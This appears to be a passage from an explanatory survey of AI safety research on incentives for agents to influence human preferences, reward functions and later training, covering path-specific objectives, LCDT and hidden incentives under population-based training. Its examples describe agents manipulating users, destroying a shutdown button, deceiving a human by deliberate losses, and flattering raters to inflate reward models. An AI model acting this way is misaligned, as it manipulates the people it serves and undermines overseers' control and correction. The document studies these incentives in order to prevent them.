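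But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent arrives, he currently prefers more of the same, and the agent supplies it, even though he would return to his earlier views if it did nothing for a single step. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again periodically doesn't necessarily help, because he will give the same answer as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist.

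They also worked out what a TI-ignoring agent would do in three other examples.

| Person | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist | leaves him alone | keeps showing him conspiracy theories |
| Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life | encourages him to become one | stops encouraging him |
| A reader who loses trust after seeing clickbait | shows clickbait | shows news |
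| Diana, who is tired until she exercises | leaves her alone | nudges her to exercise |

The examples of Derek and the reader show that an agent can change people's preferences without any incentive to do so. The agent encourages Derek because his present self wants to write poetry, and it doesn't take his later unhappiness into account. Rereading his preferences at each step helps, because an agent that stuck to his original ambition would have kept him writing poetry indefinitely, but he has already become a poet by the time the agent stops.

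Carroll and colleagues accept that scoring with fixed preferences removes what they call direct incentives to influence a person. Under their own broader definition, however, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, even as a by-product. Much of the disagreement is therefore about side effects. Researchers who work on removing incentives generally assume that accidental influence does less harm than influence the agent gains from, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave side effects and the choice of a good reward function to later work, so the objection limits the usefulness of their result without contradicting it.

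The objection is also stronger for some reward functions than for others. If the function is a program that developers edit deliberately, the present version is the last one they approved, so it is reasonable to follow it until they change it. But a person's tastes can shift during a conversation without anyone approving the change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. A TI-ignoring agent that follows her present preferences would place the order. While she still wanted to eat well, a TI-considering agent would have tried to keep her from changing her mind. It's not obvious that Alice should want either from an assistant.

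Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One scores each step with the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing, which is close to the counterfactual approach with inaction as the safe policy. Under this objective, the AI would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The AI would also have no incentive to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. The most cautious objective allows only policies that all of the person's possible selves rate at least as highly as inaction, so for both Bob and Diana the AI could only do nothing.

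Diana's case has the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's. Many people would still say that nudging a tired person to exercise is acceptable, or even kind, but that turning someone into a conspiracy theorist is not. An objective that uses only the reward functions and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so the designer has to judge separately which changes are legitimate.

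## Path-specific objectives: counting only some effects of an action

Path-specific objectives score an action only by its effects along causal paths the designer has chosen, and treat everything else as if the agent had acted in some default way. This lets a designer give an agent no reward for changing a person's preferences, even if the designer can't say which changes would be good. The same method works for reward programs or any other part of the world. Decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimization are both special cases. The mathematics comes from causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what.

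### Splitting an effect by its paths

Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), considers a drug that treats a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Let $X$ be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 otherwise, $Z$ the number of aspirin tablets, and $Y$ a health score. The drug acts on health along two paths:

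$$X \to Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \to Z \to Y.$$

Suppose a patient takes one tablet without the drug and three with it, and that $Y = 4X + Z + XZ$. The patient scores 1 without the drug and 10 with it, so the total effect is 9.

The natural direct effect is the change in score when the patient takes the drug but still takes only the one aspirin tablet they would have taken without it. The score is then 6, so the direct effect is 5. The natural indirect effect is the change in score when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes the three tablets they would have taken with it. The score is then 3, so the indirect effect is 2. The two effects add up to 7 rather than the total effect of 9 because the term $XZ$ contributes another 2 only when both the drug and the aspirin change.

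In symbols, let $Z_x$ be the value $Z$ would have if $X$ were $x$, and let $x^*$ be the reference value, here no drug. The natural direct effect is

$$Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}.$$

The natural direct effect differs from the drug's effect when everyone takes the same dose of aspirin. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because they would have taken no aspirin without the drug. If a doctor prescribed aspirin to everyone, the drug would work for this patient. The natural direct effect is useful for questions such as whether the drug would still help if its manufacturer stopped it from causing headaches.

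The definition of a control incentive uses the same technique. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in Pearl's terms, it requires a natural indirect effect through the variable.

In larger graphs, one chooses a set of arrows to keep. Each variable receives the new values of its causes along these arrows and, along all others, the values those causes would have had under $x^*$. The path-specific effect is the change in $Y$ in this edited model. A variable can therefore pass its new value along one arrow and its old value along another. For example, if $Z$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $W$, and only the path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ counts, then $W$ receives the new value of $Z$, while $Y$ receives the old value of $Z$ along the direct arrow.

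### Robust and delicate states

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt turn this measure of an effect into an objective for an agent to maximize. They divide the state at each step into a robust state $S_t$ and a delicate state $Z_t$. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. The possible values may have no acceptable ranking, as with a person's political views, or nobody may trust the designers to write the ranking down. A reward program can't reliably punish its own alteration, because the altered program may no longer contain the punishment. The law may forbid the obvious reward, as when the delicate state is a market price that the agent could manipulate. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as a legal system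 may ask judges to ignore the political consequences of their rulings.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function isn't enough, because the agent can still gain indirectly from changing it. For example, the recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users' opinions.

To define the objective, let $a$ be the action under evaluation at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $\bar a$ a default action. Let $\mathcal U$ be the return. The agent maximizes the expected value of

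$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the return if the agent takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had under $\bar a$. The robust state responds to $a$ as usual. A path-specific effect would also subtract the return under $\bar a$, but that amount is the same for every $a$ and doesn't change the ranking. If giving the drug were the action and aspirin the delicate state, the agent would value the drug at 6 instead of 10.

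The proof that no control incentive remains uses only the graph. In general, $A_t$, $S_t$ and $Z_t$ can all affect both $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$. Since later actions follow the fixed policy $\pi$, the diagram has a single decision, $A_t$. Filling in the delicate state removes two sets of arrows, for every step $t'$ from $t$ onward:

$$A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}.$$

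The only remaining arrow into $Z_{t'+1}$ comes from $Z_{t'}$. This chain of arrows starts at $Z_t$, which was settled before the agent acted, so no directed path runs from $A_t$ to any later delicate state. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the objective, so the agent has no control incentive on the delicate state.

Both sets of arrows must be removed. If only the first set were removed, the agent could still influence the delicate state through the robust state, for example by parking a cart where a pedestrian has to step aside. The arrows out of the delicate state can stay, so the agent can take the pedestrian into account when it chooses a route.

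*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this kind of result to intention. Under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An agent that optimizes the edited model may still change the delicate state, because the removed arrows still exist in the real world, but it doesn't do so as a means to its end.

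### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
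| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | the person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans in an edited model where the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short way is always blocked in that model, so pushing the person and then trying the short way scores 0. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1.

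In a case this simple, a designer could penalize barging. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's plan would be worth −1 and the long way would still be worth 1. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalized score only to check behaviour, because they intend the method for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

With the payoffs in the table, barging and then taking the long way ties with taking the long way immediately. Both score 1 in the edited model, because barging has no effect there and nothing penalizes delay. If the agent broke the tie by barging, it would find the short path open at the next step and take it. Any small penalty per step, such as from the ice cream melting, would make taking the long way immediately the better plan. But the objective doesn't penalize barging itself, so a small reward for barging from some other source would be enough to reverse the choice.

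The agent also responds to changes that it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that acts at random on 10% of steps. If the random choice is between the two actions that do something in the current state, the agent barges by accident with probability 0.05. At the next step it sees the person in the river, evaluates its plans from there and means to take the short way. Its expected return is

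$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 1.43,$$

which matches the published figure. (Choosing evenly among all three actions would give about 1.30.) After the penalty for accidental barging, the expected score is about 0.9. An agent that always intended to take the long way, even with the person already in the river, would score about 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this flexibility. The result in this example is uncomfortable, though, because the agent walks on to its ice cream and leaves the person in the water. Removing the incentive to influence the person's position also removes any incentive to rescue them.

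### Filling in the delicate state

With a simulator, an agent can compute the objective as follows.

1. Copy the current state into the simulator and run it under the default behaviour, recording the delicate state at each later step.
2. Return to the same starting state and, with the same random draws, simulate a candidate action followed by the policy $\pi$.
3. At each later step, overwrite the delicate state with the recorded value before computing the reward and the next robust state.
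4. Add up the rewards, repeat for the other actions, and carry out the one with the highest expected total.
5. Observe what really happened and start again from the new state.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to obtain the recorded values.

| Method | Filled-in value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | what the delicate state would have been under a trusted reference policy | a simulator of the whole system |
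| Rule for natural drift | what a hand-written or fitted rule predicts from the current state | knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
| Frozen value | the value it has now | little change over the period that matters |

They consider a baseline policy the most principled choice and the other two approximations to it. The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose the person on the path is about to walk on. If the person's position is frozen, the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If the baseline policy is to stand still, the person leaves the path in the simulation, so the agent waits a step, takes the short way and earns 10 without touching anyone. A rule that pedestrians move on after one step would have the same result.

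A bad baseline policy can undo the benefit. If the baseline policy barges, the recorded position after the first step is "in the river", and every plan that takes the short way at the second step scores 10. The agent then has no incentive to barge, but it plans as if the path were clear when it isn't. It may wait in front of the person indefinitely, or it may barge anyway, because barging and waiting score the same.

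The filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path the design removes. If the simulator filled in the person's position after that action, barging would again open the short way and score 10. A developer could make the same mistake by freezing the person's position again at every step and training the agent on the sum of the rewards. Barging would earn 0 at first, but the next frozen value would be "in the river", so the short way would then earn 10. The sum would credit that 10 to barging. Every later reward that counts toward an action has to use a delicate state computed without that action.

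Farquhar and colleagues add that the filled-in values should not depend on the agent's current policy, so that the usual convergence results for training algorithms apply. An earlier version of the idea, in Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), did use the agent's own policy. Taylor formalized Chris Olah's suggestion that an AI might maximize its reward while ignoring any effect that runs through the source code of its reward program. Her example is an AI with a shutdown button and four possible actions.

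| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. Taylor's agent treats the probability $q$ that the button is pressed as given, but $q$ must match the probability its own policy produces. Always making 10 paperclips gives $q = 1$, which makes shutting down look better, while always shutting down gives $q = 0$, which makes making 10 paperclips look better, so the only stable policy is to do each half the time. With $q = 0.5$, both actions score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

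The agent leaves the button alone, but it settles on a coin flip that nobody would have asked for. A commenter on Taylor's post asked for an AI that could react to signs of a coming shutdown and limit the damage without trying to influence the button. An independent baseline policy provides some of this, because its forecast includes whatever would have happened to the button anyway.

### Earlier methods in the same framework

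Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a delicate state and a way to fill it in.

| Method | Delicate state | Filled-in value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | the feedback mechanism | what follows from a separate action drawn from the same policy |
| Current-reward-function optimization | the reward function | the present function |
| Counterfactual reward functions | the reward function | what would have followed from a safe policy |
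| A recommender scored by a frozen preference model | the user's preferences | the preferences when the model was trained |
| Taylor's proposal | any chosen channel | what follows on average from the agent's own policy |

Decoupled approval is the least obvious case because the learner never simulates anything. The query action is the candidate and the executed action is the default. When feedback on the query arrives, the feedback mechanism is in the state the executed action left it in, which the query action did not affect. The delicate state therefore already has its counterfactual value in the real world. The supervisor supplies the rest by judging what the query action would have led to.

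Current-reward-function optimization needs a model of the robust state, but for the reward function the agent can simply fill in the one it already has. Current-reward-function optimization also assumes that the reward function is private, which fails when a trading partner reads the agent's code. The general path-specific objective suggests a way to drop this assumption, because it lets the delicate state affect the robust state. The agent can predict how the partner would react to the filled-in reward function instead of the altered one.

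Both Taylor's proposal and decoupled approval use the agent's own policy as the baseline, so the filled-in values shift as the agent learns. This is why the simple version of Q-learning went wrong in decoupled approval, and why the method needed its own convergence proofs.

### Why experiments usually can't measure these effects

Without a reliable simulator, a developer might hope to estimate the objective by experiment. An effect is identifiable from experiments if the results of every possible controlled experiment would determine its value. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found a simple test for this. An effect of $X$ on $Y$ is not identifiable if the graph contains a variable $W$ with

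- a path from $X$ to $W$ that counts,
- a path from $W$ to $Y$ that counts, and
- another path from $W$ to $Y$ that doesn't.

They call $W$ a recanting witness because it has to behave as if $X$ had one value along one path and a different value along the other. The effect is identifiable if there is no such variable and no hidden common causes link the variables in the graph. Farquhar and colleagues state this condition backwards but apply it correctly. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states it in the original direction.

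In one example graph, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. They can't answer this question because pneumonia is a recanting witness: its direct effect on survival counts, but its effect through antibiotics doesn't. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches in this graph affect survival only through painkillers.

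Avin and colleagues prove the negative result with two models that predict the same results for every experiment. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and a drug may cause or prevent a symptom in each type.

| Patient type | Model A, without drug → with drug | Model B, without drug → with drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no symptom → symptom | symptom → symptom |
| 2 | symptom → no symptom | symptom → no symptom |
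| 3 | symptom → no symptom | no symptom → no symptom |

In model A, the drug changes whether each patient has the symptom, while in model B it does so for only one patient in three. In both models, two-thirds of untreated patients and one-third of treated patients have the symptom. Researchers can't use a trial to tell the models apart, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

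A path-specific effect can depend on this difference. Suppose the symptom affects an outcome along two paths. One path carries the symptom's value with the drug, and the other carries its value without the drug. The outcome is certain if either value is "symptom", and has a 50% chance otherwise. The outcome therefore has probability 1 in model A, where every patient has the symptom in exactly one of the two conditions, and 5/6 in model B, where type 3 patients never have it.

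In a path-specific objective, the robust state is usually a recanting witness, meaning that it lies on both a path that counts and one that doesn't. The agent's action changes $S_1$, which affects later rewards directly and through the delicate state $Z_2$, but only the direct path counts. If only one step matters, the designer removes only the arrow that comes directly from the action, so there is no recanting witness and experiments are enough to estimate the effect.

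There are some ways around the problem. Avin and colleagues note that the effects are identifiable in linear models even with a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about indirect effects so that future randomized trials can test them, but the reformulation no longer closely matches the older counterfactual approach when there is a recanting witness. A simulator avoids the difficulty because, unlike a trial, it can run the same case twice with the same random draws. The result then depends on how well the simulator represents individual cases, which no experiment can fully check.

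Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the filled-in values don't depend on the action. In the barging example, a wrong guess about where the person would have walked might send the agent down a blocked path, but it wouldn't give the agent an incentive to barge.

### Side effects and stability

An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

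They also compare this to computer security. Making users type out a command before they delete a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that accidents rarely harm but a motivated agent could, because these objectives remove the agent's motive to cause harm.

Whether a real system is stable in this way is an empirical question. One harmful accident shows that it isn't, but no finite number of harmless actions can show that it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a reward function's code may be stable if it runs separately from everything else. They think political preferences may be fairly stable too, since people already hear arguments from many sides.

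The second suggestion is much less convincing for a system that talks to people all day. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize this user will still do so, because it is rewarded for showing interesting content. In their simulation of recommendations, which assumes that people come to like whatever they see, even random recommendations shifted users' preferences.

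This approach differs from methods that penalize an agent for changing its environment. Those methods would also discourage the accidental radicalization, but they discourage harmless and useful changes as well, and they need a measure of how much change is too much. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier methods in their table also depend on stability, although the papers that proposed them didn't mention it.

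### When another variable carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a more specific objection. They consider a mobile game whose AI chooses opponents for new players and earns more when the players spend more. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was decisive and buy it. To prevent this manipulation, a designer could have the AI predict purchases using the player's original ranking of the weapons instead of the ranking after the match.

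This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no better than a plain one. The player learns the same thing about fighting from losing to either sword. The AI predicts that a player who still ranked the two equally would buy the cheaper one, so it gains nothing by showing off the flashy sword.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace changes the player's ranking of the weapons, but it also teaches them how to use one. If the sword costs 5 and the mace costs 20 (made-up prices), the AI has the following data.

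| Opponent's weapon | Player has learned about | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| sword | swords | original | 5 |
| mace | maces | changed | 20 |
| mace | maces | original | never observed |

The counterfactual objective depends on the last row. One model that fits the data predicts purchases from the ranking and fills in 5. Another predicts them from what the player has learned and fills in 20. Under the second model, the AI keeps matching players against opponents with maces, just as it would without the safeguard. This can happen because the two variables have mutual information, meaning that each carries information about the other, so a model can predict purchases from the variable the designer left alone instead of the one the designer replaced.

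More data would help only if some players showed the missing combination, and those players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then plan for every player based on what the artist did.

In the comments on the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that removing a control incentive doesn't protect a variable from influence, especially when the variable and the objective are statistically dependent. They said the term describes an agent's instrumental goals, not its side effects, and renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than ordinary side effects because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

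Armstrong's reply seems right for learned models. The theorem still holds, since no path runs through the player's ranking, but a path does run through the player's knowledge, and the AI influences that knowledge by the same means and with the same result. The theorem covers only the variables that the designer has marked as delicate, and a learned predictor may rely on others that change along with them. The designer could mark the player's knowledge as delicate too, but each added variable leaves the AI fewer ways to pursue its objective.

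Armstrong and Gorman suggest choosing counterfactuals about a random future event, such as the erasure of a counterfactual oracle's answer. The event is independent of everything the AI does now, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it.

The construction does work in other cases. Another commenter on the post described a site that offers a reader five posts in turn, where the reader leaves after declining one. The reader accepts each cat post with probability 50%. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but a reader who accepts it grows fond of pandas and accepts every later panda post. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change of opinion expects about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it chooses cats. It gives up about half of the available clicks, but it no longer chooses posts in order to change the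 reader's mind. If every available post changed people's opinions, the agent would still change them.

### Cutting every link to other agents

Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, remove paths by a general rule, so the designer doesn't have to choose them one by one. They modify causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. An agent that follows LCDT ("lonely CDT") first cuts the last link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions, so it assumes that nothing it does now will affect what anyone decides. It then assigns each of those decisions a probability distribution based on a fixed guess about its own behaviour.

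LCDT is meant to rule out deception, which works by changing what someone else decides. In one test problem, an agent earns points for matching a human's choices over several rounds. If it gets every earlier round wrong, the human will copy it in the last round, which carries a large reward. A CDT agent therefore deliberately fails to match the human in the earlier rounds. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the human, so it tries to match the human in every round.

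LCDT limits an agent much more than a path-specific objective does, since a path-specific objective can still let the agent take some of a person's responses into account. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to have any effect. It is also indifferent between all its actions if its reward is a human's approval. This makes LCDT unsuitable for most of the feedback-based training that decoupled approval is meant for, and Hubinger and Shimi propose using it mainly to simulate other systems.

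LCDT also needs a world model that labels which parts are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, with no single part marked as an agent, LCDT leaves the causal links to that person in place and the agent may deceive them. LCDT also allows long-term plans that don't pass through anyone's decision, such as starting to build a factory that the agent expects to finish later.

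A commenter on the post translates LCDT into causal influence diagrams and finds that it removes control incentives on later decisions. The commenter also points out that Hubinger and Shimi leave open what the agent's fixed guess about its own behaviour may depend on. Settling this is much the same as choosing a baseline policy.

### What the designer has to supply

A path-specific objective needs a causal graph with separate variables for the robust and delicate states. Separating them is easy in a gridworld but hard elsewhere. A learned world model may represent a room and the people in it with the same set of numbers, in which case the graph has no separate arrow to the people that a designer could remove.

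The agent, or at least its designer, must also be able to observe the delicate state. A camera can show where a pedestrian is, but a recommender has to infer a person's beliefs from clicks. Carey and colleagues suggested learning a model of users' original opinions by showing each user only one post. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post observed that this throws away most of the data and may make the recommendations much worse.

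Setting the baseline also requires predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For a reward function stored in a file, freezing its present value is usually accurate enough. For a person who uses an assistant for years, the right baseline is unclear, because without it the person would have read other things, talked to other people and perhaps used another assistant.

Deciding which parts of the state count as delicate is both an ethical and a technical choice. A designer who wants an assistant to nudge one user to exercise, but not to turn another into a conspiracy theorist, would have to represent these preferences as separate variables and decide which ones the agent may be rewarded for influencing.

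## Influence that pays off through later training

When a company retrains its reward model on users' ratings, an assistant's answers can change how the company scores later answers. An ordinary policy gradient does not reward this influence, because each update treats the reward model, the users and the data as fixed. But an outer loop, which selects or adjusts learners by how well they do after further training, can reward this influence even if every update inside the loop is myopic.

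### What an ordinary update leaves out

Flattering answers may make raters more generous, so the next reward model gives higher scores. A news site may drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, leaving readers whose clicks it predicts more accurately. If an assistant avoids a topic, the next reward model has no ratings on that topic to learn from.

A reward model with parameter $\phi$ gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(y)$. The policy gradient averages $r_\phi(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's answers, using the current value of $\phi$. If flattery today changes $\phi$ so that next month's answers score higher, the higher scores multiply the gradients of next month's answers, not those of the answers that caused the change. Training can still produce flattery if the current reward model overrates it, but it does not reinforce flattery for its effect on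 later reward models.

*SAIL* (2024) pointed out that most methods for training on fresh human feedback ignore how the reward model's data depends on the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what the policy's update leaves out. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward-model parameter after retraining on the answers of policy $\theta$, and let $J$ be the policy's expected score. The full gradient is

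$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The ordinary policy gradient is $\partial J/\partial\theta$ alone. The remaining term, called parameter steering, measures how much the policy gains by changing the reward model.

### How an outer loop rewards the influence

Imagine a company that trains several versions of an assistant, each with its own users and its own reward model. After a month it keeps the version with the highest average score. Let $x$ be the amount of flattery in a version's behaviour at the start, $\theta'$ its policy after the month's training and $\phi'$ its retrained reward model. Its later performance $J(\theta', \phi')$ changes with $x$ as follows:

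$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta'}\frac{d\theta'}{dx} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi'}\frac{d\phi'}{dx}.$$

In the simplest case, $J = q + \phi$, where $q$ is the quality of the answers and $\phi$ is the generosity of the reward model. If one unit of flattery lowers quality by 0.2 and raises generosity by 0.5, $J$ changes by $-0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3$, so the outer loop reinforces flattery. With $\phi$ held fixed, the same flattery would lower $J$ by 0.2.

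*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) shows that a language model can learn to exploit a horizon of this kind. Two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, played 20-round episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One copy updated after every episode. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five episodes and used its total reward across them, so its return included the effects of its play on the opponent's learning.

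When both copies learned in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting and each earned 1.00 per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. For a while during training, the shaper cooperated at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then it slowly cooperated less. The shaper also saw a summary of earlier play, but giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode did not have the same effect.

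The influence can also be benign. In a game where both players gain by coordinating, a shaper raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. The games were simple, with one-word moves, and the other learner was a player, not a reward model. But a policy's behaviour can also steer a reward model that retrains on the policy's answers, and a return that spans several retrainings would reward the policy for doing so.

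### Blocked derivatives and measured scores

If the outer loop follows a derivative, a developer can use a stop-gradient to remove the part that passes through $\phi$. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a value as a constant when computing derivatives. In the flattery example, the outer loop would then receive $-0.2$ and discourage flattery.

A stop-gradient doesn't work if the outer loop compares results. A company that keeps the best-scoring version never computes a derivative, and the stop-gradient doesn't change the scores. Suppose one version is honest, with quality 1, and another uses one unit of flattery.

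| Version | Quality $q$ | Generosity $\phi$ | Measured score | Score with $\phi$ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If the company selects by measured score, it keeps the flattering version. If it instead computes every score with $\phi$ held at the same baseline, it keeps the honest one. The second method is a path-specific objective with the reward model as the delicate state.

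As with other delicate states, the baseline must not depend on the behaviour being scored, so the company can't freeze each version's reward model afresh every month. Holding $\phi$ fixed in the score doesn't remove every effect of the changed reward model, because the version still trains against it in the meantime. If that training makes its answers better or worse, $q$ will change. To exclude this effect, the company would have to repeat the training with the baseline reward model.

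### Two tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that an outer loop can undo myopia. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. Krueger et al. call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

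They built two tests simple enough that a learner should act on any revealed incentive. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 on the next step, instead of having variance $\sigma^2$. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25 and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's expected error. A learner that counts both steps therefore gains by doing this if $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, while one that counts only the current step should predict 0.

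The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it has learned to give up reward now to improve its own future situation.

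Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though each learner's own updates were as myopic as before. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of replacement, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner to copy.

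### Selection that looks at a single step

Population-based training can cause failures even when it doesn't judge learners over a longer period. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored each learner only on the last step of the interval, and Krueger and colleagues saw failures even when the interval was one step long. They attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous move. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it is probably benefiting from that earlier move.

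They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 0.5, so selection copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy scores 0.5 because its own environment still records a cooperative move, while the original defector scores −0.5 and is replaced with the copy. They say this cycle repeats, but by their own reward table both defectors now score −0.5, below the cooperators' 0. Selection then replaces the defectors with cooperators one at a time, and all five are cooperating again within a few more steps, even though each selection step uses only one reward.

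Two control experiments separate the effects of a long horizon and of correlation. In one, the outer loop used a policy gradient on the total reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the horizon were responsible. The other had no outer loop, only Q-learning on immediate rewards, and 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. This is the same confounding that made the simple Q-learning version of decoupled approval learn to tamper. However, the learner always learned to defect unless it started with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation recorded as its previous move.

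### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment, moving to a new one at every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to an environment before the next selection. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the gain of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. In any state, a learner scores 0.5 less by cooperating than by defecting, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

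The flattery example works the same way. If all the versions of the assistant shared one reward model, flattery by one version would raise every version's score equally. The flattering version would still be 0.2 behind, so the company would keep the honest one. Sharing would protect less against flattery if the outer loop followed the derivative of a version's own score. If $n$ versions contributed equally to the reward model's data, that derivative would be $-0.2 + 0.5/n$, which still favours flattery when $n$ is 2.

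Swapping brought undesirable behaviour close to the level of ordinary learners in both tests and eliminated the Q-learning failures. It worked less well for populations of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method assumes that the environments don't affect one another and stay similar enough for the same behaviour to suit all of them. Copies of a two-move game stay similar, but groups of people may diverge when they are exposed to different recommendations.

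### Recommendations and drifting preferences

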